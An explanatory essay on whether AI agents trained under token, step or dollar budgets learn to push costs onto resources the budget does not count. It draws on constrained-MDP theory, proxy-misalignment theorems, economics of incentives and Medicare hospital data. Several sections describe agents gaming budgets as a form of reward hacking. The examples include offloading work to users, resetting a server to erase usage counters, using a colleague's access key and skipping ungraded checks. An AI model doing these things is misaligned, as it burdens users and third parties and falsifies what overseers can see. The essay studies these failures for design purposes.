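# Do budget-constrained agents learn to shift costs onto unmetered resources?

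## What does a budget count, and what does it leave out?

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act as well as write. People use agents to repair software, search the web, answer questions about data and manage inventory. Because an agent can run for a long time on its own, whoever deploys it usually sets a budget, such as a limit on tokens, steps or dollars. The budget counts only some of the resources the agent uses. This raises the question of whether an agent that learns to stay within its budget does so partly by using more of the resources the budget doesn't count.

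A *metered budget* is a limit or a price on a resource whose use somebody measures and charges to the agent. An *unmetered resource* is anything the agent can use up, at a cost to someone, without a charge to its budget. The *full cost* of a task is the sum of its metered and unmetered costs, whoever bears them. *Cost shifting* means lowering the metered cost of a task by raising its unmetered cost.

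### How an agent works

A language model produces text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To act, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a request to run a command or search the web. The program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result as text. This is a *tool call*, and it is also an API call when the request goes to another program's interface, such as that of a music or payments app. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the cycle in its developer documentation as the model evaluating the prompt, calling tools, receiving the results and repeating until the task is complete. One pass through the cycle is a *step*, also called a turn or a round.

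The harness typically resends the whole history of the run to the model at every step, which greatly increases cost. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded eight models on 500 software repair tasks and found that the text the models read cost more than the text they wrote. On average, a coding agent used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single reasoning problem. They report that for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a written token cost roughly 80 times as much as a token read from the provider's cache, yet cache reads were still the largest part of the bill.

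Developers improve agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The result is a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to do errands in simulated apps. The reward was 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one. Their training program ran eight attempts at each task and compared each score with the average of the eight.

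### Three forms of budget

A budget can stop the agent once it is spent. Under Anthropic's *Session budgets*, the platform adds up a session's cost before each new request to the model and issues no more once the total reaches the cap. A request already under way still finishes, so a session with a cap of 50 cents can pause at 53. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether agents can predict their own spending, was harsher: it ended any run that passed its token cap and counted it as a failure.

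A budget can also be a penalty in the training reward, so the agent can overspend but its score suffers. The simplest penalty that Lamb and colleagues compared gives no reward to a run that exceeds its budget, even if the run solves the task. A stricter one gives such a run −1, and another subtracts from the reward for every unit the agent spends, starting with its first action. A penalty doesn't stop the agent from overspending after training, so Lamb and colleagues still recommend a cut-off wherever the limit is strict.

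The budget can also be a number in the prompt. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of accounting tasks, converted a five-dollar allowance for one model into 1,041,660 tokens. It stated that figure in the instructions and reported how many tokens were left at every step. Anthropic's *Task budgets* feature shows the model a running countdown, which the documentation calls "a soft hint, not a hard cap".

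Designers often combine the forms. *Brief Is Better* (2026) told models to reason within a set number of tokens, cut the reasoning off at that number, and then allowed up to 256 more tokens for the answer. Lamb and colleagues put the number in every prompt and varied what happened to runs that exceeded it. The forms differ in how they affect learning. A penalty changes the model itself, as does a cut-off applied during training, because a run that ends early earns no reward, whereas a number in the prompt can only bring out habits the model already has.

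### The cost map

Every budget needs a rule that says how much each action takes from it. This rule is the *cost map*. If $b_t$ is the budget left at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $\kappa$ the cost map, the budget shrinks like this:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t - \kappa(a_t)$$

Lamb and colleagues used three cost maps for the same kind of agent. One charges 1 for each step, another charges 1 for each API call the code executes, and the third charges for each token the model generates. An invented run shows how much their totals can differ. A user asks the agent to delete six old playlists. In the first step, the agent looks up two pages of documentation, which returns 3,000 tokens of text. In the second, it makes one call to list the playlists. In the third, it runs a loop that deletes the six playlists, and in the fourth, it makes the call that reports the task complete. It writes 600 tokens of reasoning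 and code in total.

| What the budget counts | Charge for the run | What the run uses free of charge |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 4 | Reasoning, code, all ten API calls, the text that comes back |
| API calls | 10 | Reasoning, plain code, any number of steps |
| Generated tokens | 600 | API calls, the 3,000 tokens of documentation |

If the agent had deleted the playlists one step at a time, it would have been charged for 9 steps instead of 4, but still for 10 calls. The experiment's prompts included these counting rules. Under a call budget, the prompt stated that "thinking and plain code are free", and under a token budget, that the environment's replies were free.

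Even two token budgets can count different things. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), which also tests agents on AppWorld, counts every input token each time the harness sends it, at $0.195 per million, and every generated token at $1.56 per million. In the playlist run, the model rereads the 3,000 tokens of documentation in each of the three later steps. At those prices, these 9,000 input tokens cost nearly twice as much as everything the agent wrote, but the cost map of Lamb and colleagues leaves them out. Anthropic's countdown lies in between, since it counts a tool's result only once, when it first arrives. In the last turn of the company's worked example, the user's program sends about 13,000 tokens, but only the 1,200 new ones count.

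Budgets in dollars count more kinds of consumption. Anthropic's session budget adds together tokens at list price, web searches at $10 per thousand and running time at $0.08 an hour. Fetching a web page has no fee, so it isn't counted, and when several threads of one session run at once, the overlapping time counts only once. The documentation gives the general reason: "A budget can only track consumption the platform can price." *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, likewise sums the token charges over all steps and adds a charge for each tool call, but its formula has no term for anyone's time. Some budgets count much less than either of these. In *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* (2026), an agent chooses at each step between a large model and a small one, and the budget in its prompt counts only calls to the large model. Calls to the small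 model are limited only by the overall cap on steps.

### The constrained decision problem

The standard theory for problems of this kind is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or constrained MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a situation by its states, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the reward. The constrained version adds costs and a limit on them. Its usual reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which, in the summary of its present publisher, Routledge, considers a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays short while pushing throughput up. Later work, including *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) and *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023), writes the problem in roughly this form:

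$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le B$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $C$ is the cost and $B$ is the budget. The problem is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most $B$. Both papers also give later steps less weight, but that makes no difference here.

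"Expected" means averaged over runs. With $B = 10$, a policy that spends 2 on half its runs and 18 on the other half satisfies the constraint, even though half its runs go over budget. A user with a limit on each job would not accept that. For two of their reward designs, Lamb and colleagues therefore aimed instead to have at most 5 percent of runs go over budget at each budget size.

The constraint covers only the costs that someone wrote into $C$. If $U$ is the unmetered cost, the full cost is $C + U$, but nothing in the formula limits $U$. Two policies with the same reward and the same $C$ are equally good solutions, even if one imposes a thousand times as much unmetered cost on bystanders. A constrained MDP can hold several cost functions, each with its own limit, so the mathematics doesn't force the omission. Lin and colleagues built a warehouse simulation that limits money, weeks and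 storage space all at once. But someone has to think of each cost, find a way to measure it and add it to the problem.

### What budgets usually omit

Some of the resources that budgets leave out are computational. An agent may start a *sub-agent*, a separate model run that takes over part of the task, or leave a program running in the background. Budgets cover these unevenly. In Docker's agent software, delegated sessions draw on a shared budget, but the budget isn't enforced on runs that go through an external harness. Storage rarely appears in a cost map. In *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents prepare search tools for collections of thousands of data files and then answer questions under a cap on steps. One of the resulting indexes took up 6 gigabytes, none of which counted against the cap.

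Other costs fall on people outside the run. When an agent fetches a web page, the site's owner pays to serve it. When it uses an access key that a colleague left in a shared folder, the colleague's account is charged. A cost map can also fail to reflect how much an action spends from the user's own accounts. If it counts every API call as one unit, a hundred-dollar payment and a song lookup use the same amount of the budget.

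A budget can also leave out human time. Docker's time limit, for example, measures the time that agents spend working. An agent uses a few dozen tokens to ask the user a question, but the user may spend ten minutes looking for the answer. A coding agent saves tokens by submitting a long change with no tests or explanation, but the reviewer then has to work out what the change does.

### Four behaviours to keep apart

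Using less of what the budget counts and more of something else is often good. In *harmless substitution*, the full cost falls along with the metered use. For example, an agent on a step budget might put six independent API calls into one block of code instead of using six steps. It then makes the same number of calls but reads its history fewer times.

In *cost shifting*, an agent reduces its metered use of one resource by moving the burden to something or someone the meter doesn't cover. For example, an agent short of tokens might ask its user to find a file that it could have found with two searches. This counts as shifting even if the total cost doesn't rise, but the harmful cases are those in which it does. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a measurement in which removing 38.4 percent of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8 percent, because the agent took extra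 turns to work out what was missing and read it again. This shows how a saving can turn into a loss, although here the saving came from a change to the agent's input and not from the agent's own choice.

*Breaking an explicit rule* is a different matter. The smaller models that Lamb and colleagues started from had the token budget in their prompt, but before any further training, the 9-billion-parameter model stayed within it in fewer than half of its runs. The meter correctly recorded this overspending. It needn't involve any strategy, since a model may be bad at estimating how much it will write.

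*Tampering with the meter* means making the record false. For example, Docker keeps its budget counters in memory, and restarting the server resets them to zero. A hypothetical agent with permission to restart the server could do so to keep using resources, which would erase the evidence of its past consumption without changing how much it had consumed.

The question here is whether optimization under a budget teaches agents to shift costs. Where a designer meant the budget to hold down the full cost, learned cost shifting is a case of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the reward as written while failing at what it was meant to measure. Overspending and tampering matter mostly because they are easy to mistake for cost shifting.

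In practice these categories are hard to tell apart, especially shifting and harmless substitution, because distinguishing those two requires measuring the unmetered costs. Among the tools of Yang and colleagues, for example, one catalogue took about four minutes, some forty calls to a text-indexing model and 93 megabytes to build. The agent then used it on all 80 test questions, and on one of them it finished within four steps, where an agent without the catalogue needed nine or ten. If building the catalogue adds $P$ to the full cost and using it saves $s$ per question, the full cost falls only after more than $P/s$ questions. The step budget does not show where that point lies. Yang and colleagues warn that it "does not reflect the actual cost of an episode", and they estimate token costs separately. But that estimate covers answering questions, not the work of the five other agents that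 proposed, wrote and checked the tools.

Permission also makes these cases harder to classify. If an agent reasons at length because its prompt describes reasoning as free, it is doing what its designers invited, though somebody still pays for the computation. Using the colleague's access key shifts a cost and probably breaks a rule too. Resets are just as hard to classify. In Anthropic's developer toolkit, clearing the conversation resets the dollar budget by design, so clearing it could be ordinary housekeeping or a way around the cap.

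## Why would an optimizer move costs to what is not counted?

If an agent can do a task in two ways and the budget counts only one of them, training under that budget favours the uncounted one, however much it burdens somebody else.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. An agent has to check ten figures in a report. It can check a figure itself, which takes 2,000 tokens, or it can ask the user, who needs a minute to look it up. At $10 per million tokens, the agent's own check costs $0.02. At $30 an hour, the user's minute costs $0.50. The few tokens that a question takes are too cheap to matter here. If the agent asks about $x$ of the ten figures, the costs in dollars are:

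$$\text{metered cost} = 0.02\,(10 - x) \qquad\qquad \text{full cost} = 0.20 + 0.48\,x$$

Each question takes two cents off the meter and adds 48 cents to the full cost.

The reward depends only on whether the figures get checked, so without a budget the agent has no reason to prefer either method. Suppose it normally does the checks itself and uses the other method only as far as a budget gives it a reason to.

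| Budget | Own checks | Questions to the user | Token cost | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Cap of 8,000 tokens | 4 | 6 | $0.08 | $3.08 |
| Price on tokens, minutes free | 0 | 10 | $0.00 | $5.00 |

With the cap, the agent has enough tokens to check four figures and passes the other six to the user. With the per-token penalty, every token lowers the reward, so the agent does better by asking the user about all ten. Someone who saw only the token count would conclude that the task now took no work, although the user is checking every figure.

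The budget would have the same effect if the user could answer at a glance. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour, two cents covers 2.4 seconds of it, so a question lowers the full cost if it takes less time than that and raises it if it takes more. Quick questions would be harmless substitution and slow ones harmful cost shifting, but the agent has the same incentive to ask either kind because its reward doesn't count the user's time.

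### The price of an omitted resource

The usual way to solve a constrained MDP turns the limit into a price. Let $R$ be the total reward of a run, $C$ its metered cost and $B$ the budget. The *Lagrangian* is:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] - B\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of metered cost. Each $\lambda$ has a policy that maximizes $L$, and the method looks for the $\lambda$ at which this maximum is smallest. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) works out this approach for problems with countably many states. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that it gives the same best value as the original problem whenever rewards are bounded and at least one policy stays within the limits with room to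 spare.

At the solution, $\lambda$ equals the *shadow price* of the budget, which is how much more reward the agent could earn if the budget were one unit larger. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates this with a factory that must limit its carbon emissions. Producing a unit with dirty energy costs 2 and emits 3 tons, while producing it with clean energy costs 5 and emits half a ton. The shadow price of a ton is 1.20. Adding this to the production costs gives 2 + 3 × 1.20 = 5.60 for dirty energy and 5 + 0.5 × 1.20 = 5.60 for clean energy. The factory is therefore indifferent between the two, and the best policy mixes them in one of its states. The factory takes the full cost of clean energy into account because it pays all of it. If a neighbour paid 3 of the 5, both kinds would cost the factory 2. It would then switch to clean energy at any carbon price above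 zero, and the neighbour's bill would not affect its choice.

A resource that the designer left out doesn't appear in the Lagrangian, which is the same as including it at a price of zero. Suppose an agent can move a piece of work to an unmetered resource without changing its reward. The move saves $\Delta C$ of metered cost and uses an extra $\Delta U$ of the unmetered resource. If $\mu$ is the price on the unmetered resource, the move pays when:

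$$\lambda\,\Delta C > \mu\,\Delta U$$

With $\mu = 0$ and a positive $\lambda$, any saving is enough, no matter how large $\Delta U$ is. The theory predicts cost shifting because of this inequality.

A free substitute also distorts the shadow price. Suppose each checked figure adds $1 to the reward and the user is away. Under the cap of 8,000 tokens, the agent checks four figures, and 2,000 more tokens would let it check a fifth. The shadow price is then $1 per 2,000 tokens, or $500 per million, which is fifty times what the tokens cost. A designer who saw this would raise the cap. Once the user is back and answers for free, the agent gets all ten figures checked with or without the extra tokens, so the shadow price is zero and the cap appears to do no harm. In *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing* (2023), the multiplier is zero if even the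 most expensive policy fits the budget and positive if that policy exceeds it. Here the agent's usual policy needs 20,000 tokens, far over the cap, but the multiplier is still zero because asking the user earns the same reward and uses no metered tokens.

Designers who train with such prices often let the training program find them. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CLAUSE*, trained three cooperating agents to answer questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. They put one price on each change to the working set of facts, one on each step, and one on each token of evidence that goes to the model writing the answer. After each round of training, the program adjusts every price according to how far average use was from its limit $\beta_k$:

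$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \rho\,(\bar{C}_k - \beta_k)\big)$$

Here $\bar{C}_k$ is the average use of resource $k$ and $\rho$ sets the speed of adjustment. A step counts as one unit however many candidate facts the agents score in it, so scoring has a price of zero. Two of the rewards that Lamb and colleagues compared also use a separate learned price for each budget size, but each policy has a price on only one resource (steps, calls or tokens).

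In the ten-check task, this rule can push the agent further than the limit requires. The agent starts at 20,000 tokens against a limit of 8,000, so the price rises. While the price is above zero, asking the user a question scores better than running a check, because the question uses no counted tokens. The agent therefore asks more questions. At six questions, its token use meets the limit and the price stops rising, but the price takes a while to fall back to zero, and until it does, the agent keeps moving checks to the user. Nothing then pushes the agent to take those checks back, so training could end anywhere between six and ten questions.

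This is compatible with another result of Paternain and colleagues, who show that limits and fixed prices trace out the same Pareto front, meaning the set of outcomes in which nothing can improve without something else getting worse. The front covers only what the problem counts. If the problem counts only reward and tokens, the front for the ten-check task is a single point, with ten figures checked and no tokens spent. Under a cap, the policy in which the agent does four checks itself earns the same reward as this point, so which of the two the agent follows depends only on its habit.

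### Putting a price on minutes

Suppose the designer also charges the agent $p$ dollars a minute for the user's time. The agent then compares $0.02 in tokens for its own check with $p$ for a question, so it stops asking once $p$ is above two cents. The designer doesn't need to know that a minute is really worth 50 cents, because even an estimate twenty times too low would bring the full cost back down to $0.20. If the designer doubles the token price to make the agent more frugal, the threshold also doubles, to four cents.

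Under the cap, by contrast, the agent keeps asking until $p$ exceeds $1. It does its four checks as before, but for each of the other six figures, its only alternative to asking is to leave the figure unchecked and lose $1 of reward. If the designer charges the correct price of 50 cents, the agent still asks six questions and the full cost is still $3.08. At $1.10, it stops asking but leaves those six figures unchecked.

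Given the cap, the agent is right to ask, since the question takes 50 cents of the user's time and the check is worth $1. The problem is that the cap is too low, which the price on minutes makes clear. Another 2,000 tokens would now save one 50-cent question, so the shadow price of tokens rises from zero to $250 per million, 25 times what they cost. Raising the cap to 20,000 tokens would bring the full cost back to $0.20. A rough price on the missing resource is therefore enough if the metered resource also has a price, but with a hard cap the designer also has to get the cap right.

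### A general result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a much more general version of this argument. In their model, a human relies on a robot to change the world but can give it only an incomplete description of what to aim for. A state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, all of which the human wants more of. The model makes these assumptions:

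- The human's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute.
- A state is feasible if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and also rises strictly with every attribute. Once resources are used up, more of one attribute therefore means less of another.
- Each attribute $i$ has a lower bound $b_i$.
- The robot maximizes a *proxy*, a continuous function that rises strictly with some of the attributes, but fewer than $L$, and ignores the rest.
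- The robot moves gradually through feasible states, and its proxy score approaches the highest feasible value.

Here $C$ describes the limits of the world and not the metered cost of a run. Theorem 1 states that if the robot's path settles at some state $s^*$, then every attribute that the proxy ignores is at its lower bound there. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at $s^*$, some ignored attribute $k$ is above its lower bound.
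2. Lower $k$ slightly. Because $C$ rises strictly with every attribute, this makes $C$ smaller and frees some resources.
3. Use these resources to raise an attribute $j$ that the proxy counts. Because $C$ is continuous, a small enough increase keeps the state feasible.
4. The proxy ignores $k$ and rises with $j$, so the new state has a higher score than $s^*$.
5. But the robot's score approaches the highest feasible value along a path that settles at $s^*$, so no feasible state can score higher than $s^*$. The assumption in step 1 must be false.

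The ten-check task fits this model if one attribute is the number of checks the agent avoids and the other is how many of the user's ten minutes stay free. Their sum is at most ten. A penalty on each token rewards only avoided checks, so the user's free minutes fall to their lower bound of zero. The theorem doesn't cover the 8,000-token cap, because once the agent is within the cap, avoiding another check doesn't raise its score, so it can stop at six questions.

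Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and the other two attributes can fall as low as zero, the system raises the counted attributes to $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$ each and lets the others fall to zero. Compared with the even split, the proxy score rises from 10 to about 14.1, while utility falls from 20 to about 14.1, a loss of almost 30 percent.

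Theorem 1 alone doesn't establish that the outcome is bad. An attribute at its lower bound may be a small loss, or none if the human would have traded it away too. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any utility level $u$, consider the set of feasible states that give the human at least $u$. If this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every $u$, then for every $u$, every proxy and every ignored attribute, there is a threshold such that optimization ends with a utility of $u$ or less whenever the attribute's lower bound is below that threshold. Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some $u$, the guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

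Roughly, compactness means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this. As the robot pushes a counted attribute higher, each further unit adds less utility for the resources it takes, until the gain is smaller than the loss from the ignored attributes. The recommendation example can't show unlimited losses, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as a case of Theorem 2. Its resource use is a sum of squares, which rises again once an attribute goes below zero. Pushing the attribute further down then uses resources instead of freeing them, and no feasible state has a utility below −20.

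Theorem 2 suggests that the harm from an incomplete budget depends on how much of the unmetered resource the agent can use up. The user in the ten-check task can lose at most ten minutes, or $5, but an agent with the same incentive could do far more damage if it could charge work to a cloud account with no spending limit. The theorem's guarantee covers every incomplete proxy, but it does not apply to the ten-check task, where costs are linear, so returns don't diminish and the compactness condition fails. In that task, an incomplete budget does little harm if it counts the expensive resource. A designer who charged only for the user's minutes and ignored tokens would get an agent that does all ten checks itself, at the lowest possible full cost.

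### Paying workers for what employers can measure

Economists reached a similar conclusion about human workers thirty years earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer and a worker who divides effort between several tasks. The employer can't see the effort, only imperfect measures of the results, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each measured result. The paper gives the example of the debate over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics of such pay argued that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

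Let $t_1$ be effort on the measured task, $t_2$ effort on the unmeasured task and $K(t_1, t_2)$ the worker's personal cost of both. The worker increases each kind of effort until a little more of it would cost as much as it pays. Nobody can pay for unmeasured work, so the worker does it only up to the point where a little more becomes a burden, which is where $K_2 = 0$ (a subscript means the rate of change with respect to that effort). If a bonus then raises $t_1$, keeping $K_2$ at zero requires:

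$$\frac{dt_2}{dt_1} = -\frac{K_{12}}{K_{22}}$$

$K_{22}$ is positive, so the sign depends on $K_{12}$. If effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly, $K_{12}$ is positive and the tasks are *substitutes*. Each extra unit of measured effort then reduces effort on the unmeasured task by $K_{12}/K_{22}$ units. If effort on one makes effort on the other less costly, the tasks are *complements*, and the bonus increases effort on both. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses the same definitions and places this model and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's within the wider theory of designing rewards from imperfect measures. If an extra unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks is worth $V_1$ and $V_2$ to the employer, the best bonus is proportional to $V_1 - V_2 K_{12}/K_{22}$, so it can be zero or negative even when the employer values the measured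 task.

Their result about building contracts is more extreme. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a job done with no care is worthless. The builder is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus, and an hour spent on care is as tiring as an hour spent on speed. Any bonus for speed, however small, then moves all of the builder's attention to speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract of this form is a fixed wage with no bonus. The token price in the ten-check task has the same all-or-nothing effect, because its two methods are also perfect substitutes and only one of them affects the agent's score.

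Most of their examples are about neglected work, but one is cost shifting in the strict sense. Factory workers whose pay depends on output may increase it by wearing out shared machines, at the expense of whoever pays for repairs. The worker in their model dislikes effort beyond some point and would limit it even if nobody measured it. A language model has no such dislike, so any pressure to save tokens has to come from its training or its instructions.

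Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapted the multitask model to AI agents. They assume that an agent's behaviour depends partly on how the designer evaluates it and partly on the designer's real goals, which it has absorbed in training. Let $\theta$ be the share that depends on evaluation. If a quality has true importance $w_i$ and the evaluation gives it weight $r_i$, the agent acts as if the quality's weight were:

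$$\theta r_i + (1-\theta)\,w_i \;\text{ if the evaluation covers it,} \qquad (1-\theta)\,w_i \;\text{ if it doesn't}$$

Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an uncovered quality than would be best for the designer, and typically puts in less. Suppose two qualities are equally important, with $w_i = 1$, the evaluation covers only one of them, with $r_i = 1$, and $\theta$ is one half. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the covered quality, although an even split would be best for the designer. This is probably more realistic than the all-or-nothing shifts above, since a model that has learned some consideration for its users won't shift every cost onto them. But Wang and Huang assume that $\theta$ is above zero and don't measure it for any model, so we can't infer from their proof how large the distortion is in practice.

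They also argue that tools make the problem worse. If each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs its own evaluation, 10 tools create up to 55 tools and pairs to evaluate, 20 tools create up to 210, and evaluation falls behind. The argument is less convincing for costs than for quality, because the cost of using two tools is often just the sum of their separate costs. A meter then needs only one entry per tool.

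### When the prediction fails

An agent can shift a cost only if it has an unmetered substitute for the metered resource. If it can't ask the user, the 8,000-token cap leaves six figures unchecked and lowers the reward by $6, while the token price has no effect because each two-cent check still earns $1. If the agent can ask but the user knows only three of the ten figures, it asks three questions under either budget. Skipping work is also a substitute if the reward doesn't reflect it. If a grader grades only five of the figures and the agent can tell which, the agent can save tokens by skipping the other five, which leaves the user with any errors in them.

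Some resources rise and fall together. An agent that reads fewer web pages to save tokens also saves the sites' owners the cost of serving them. These resources are complements in Holmstrom and Milgrom's sense, so a budget on one protects the other. The proof of Theorem 1 also fails for them, because step 3 requires that giving up some of the ignored attribute leaves room for more of a counted one. Zhao and colleagues penalized their agents for steps as a stand-in for running time, and on one set of two-step questions their system also took 18.6 percent less time than GraphRAG, an established method without such a penalty. But two resources rarely move together exactly. An agent could download fifty pages and pick out the relevant lines with a short program, which takes few tokens and a lot of bandwidth. Wang and Huang reach the same conclusion about qualities. When an uncovered quality tends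 to improve along with covered ones, the distortion gets smaller, but it disappears only if the correlation is perfect.

Using the unmetered resource may also lower the reward indirectly. Suppose the user gets 5 percent of the figures wrong, the agent gets only 1 percent wrong, and each error reduces the reward by $1. Each question to the user then loses four cents more through errors than the agent's own check does, but saves only two cents in tokens, so under the token price the agent does all the checks itself. Low ratings from irritated users could have the same effect. Under the cap, the agent still asks six questions, because the alternative to an unreliable answer is no check at all. An indirect penalty works like a price on the user's minutes, and it has to be much larger to overcome a hard cap than to overcome a small charge per token.

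An agent can't learn to use a channel that it never tries in training. If it never asks questions, no run scores higher for asking, so training has nothing to reinforce. But training can reinforce even rare behaviour. Suppose that one run in a thousand includes a question and that the training program compares runs in groups of eight. About 80 of every 10,000 groups would then contain such a run, and each time asking raised the score, training would make further questions more likely. The form of the budget also matters. One of the training methods that Lamb and colleagues compared stops every run at the limit, so the agent never learns from anything it would have done afterwards. In the ten-check task, a model that does its own checks first and saves its questions for the end would run out of tokens before it asked any. Advice doesn't guarantee that a model will use a channel either. Lamb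 and colleagues' prompts included advice to combine several calls in one step, but the model that they trained for task success alone still made only about one call per step.

The theorems describe where optimization ends up, but training may stop well before that. Suppose the recommendation system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16. As the robot raises the counted attributes, utility rises to 20 at the even split, then falls back to 16 when revenue and engagement reach 7. Stopping anywhere in between leaves the human better off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a similar rise and fall, and they also prove that utility improves if the robot can keep the ignored attributes fixed or if the human revises the proxy along the way. But early stopping doesn't always help this much. In the ten-check task, the full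 cost goes up by 48 cents with the first question, and after three questions it has risen from $0.20 to $1.64. This is because the agent's token use is already efficient, whereas the recommendation system starts with too little of what the proxy counts. An agent that wastes many tokens at first may be more like the recommendation system, since its early savings can come from cutting useless work.

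## What do people and organisations do under partial budgets?

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on partial budgets, because public payers have often limited one part of a patient's care while the rest was recorded elsewhere. In the two main cases here, from the United States and England, hospitals cut what counted against the budget and shifted some of the burden elsewhere. Researchers did not find that patients did worse overall in either case.

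### A fixed price for each admission

Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, used to pay hospitals whatever a patient's treatment had cost. From October 1983, it paid a fixed amount per admission, which depended on the diagnosis and not on the length of the stay. Hospitals then had to pay for every extra day themselves, but not for care from nursing homes and home-care agencies, which billed Medicare separately.

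Gornick and Hall, in *Trends in Medicare Use of Post-Hospital Care*, put figures for both sides next to each other:

| | 1981 | 1983 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hospital stay, in days | 10.4 | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| Patients who used a nursing home within 60 days of discharge | 3.2% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Nursing-home days per user | 27.4 | 24.1 | 21.7 |
| Patients who used home care within 60 days of discharge | 9.1% | 14.1% | 17.9% |
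| Home visits per user | 11.6 | 13.4 | 14.2 |

By these figures, every 100 patients spent about 120 fewer days in hospital in 1985 than in 1983, spent about 23 more days in nursing homes and had about 65 more home visits. The average charge was $627 for a hospital day, $114 for a nursing-home day and $54 for a home visit. At those prices, the hospital days saved were worth about $75,000 and the extra care cost about $6,100, or 8 percent of the saving. The true share is probably higher, because patients tend to need less treatment at the end of a hospital stay than at the start. If the days saved cost a third as much as an average day, the share would be about a quarter.

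Most of this shifted cost fell on Medicare itself. It paid the hospital the same amount for a shorter stay and then paid the nursing home as well. Patients who stayed in the nursing home for more than 20 days also paid part of the bill. In 1988 their share was $67.50 a day, which was sometimes as much as the nursing home charged.

The reform didn't cause all of these changes. Hospital stays had been getting shorter since 1967, when they averaged nearly 14 days, and the share of patients who used home care rose faster in the two years before the reform than in the two years after it. Hospitals also began to treat many cataract patients without admitting them. Such patients rarely need a nursing home, so the patients hospitals still admitted were more likely to need one.

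*Posthospital Care Before and After the Medicare Prospective Payment System* (Neu and Harrison, 1988) gets around this last problem by linking each patient's hospital bills to later bills from nursing homes and home-care agencies. It covers about 1.7 million discharges from 1981 and as many from 1984–85, enough to compare patients with the same diagnosis. After hip and femur operations, the share of patients going on to a nursing home rose from 28.4 to 31.1 percent, and the share receiving home care from 21.1 to 31.5 percent. Among heart failure patients, nursing-home use barely changed, but home care rose from 11.9 to 17.8 percent. Neu and Harrison concluded that care after discharge was replacing the last few days in hospital.

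Gianfrancesco, in *Prospective payment system and other effects on post-hospital services*, was more cautious, noting that changes in the mix of diagnoses seemed to explain most of the overall rise in post-hospital care. The paper's figures also give reason for caution, because Medicare's payments for the 60 days after discharge grew faster before the reform than after it in all four groups of patients. For stroke patients, they rose from $1,100 in 1981 to $1,550 in 1983, but then only to $1,825 in 1986, all in 1981 dollars.

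### Patients' condition when they left

The burden that a shorter stay puts on patients and their families doesn't appear on hospital bills. *Effects of Medicare's Prospective Payment System on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Draper, Rogers and colleagues, 2006) summarises a study of 16,758 patients from 300 hospitals in five states. Half of the patients were in hospital in 1981–82 and half in 1985–86, and all had one of five serious conditions, such as pneumonia or a hip fracture. The researchers adjusted the results for how sick the patients were on admission.

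After the reform, the share of patients who left hospital in an unstable condition rose by 3 percentage points, or 22 percent. The number who went home in that condition rose by 43 percent, which probably meant more work for their families, though the study didn't measure this. Of the patients who left unstable, 16 percent died within 90 days, compared with 10 percent of those who left stable.

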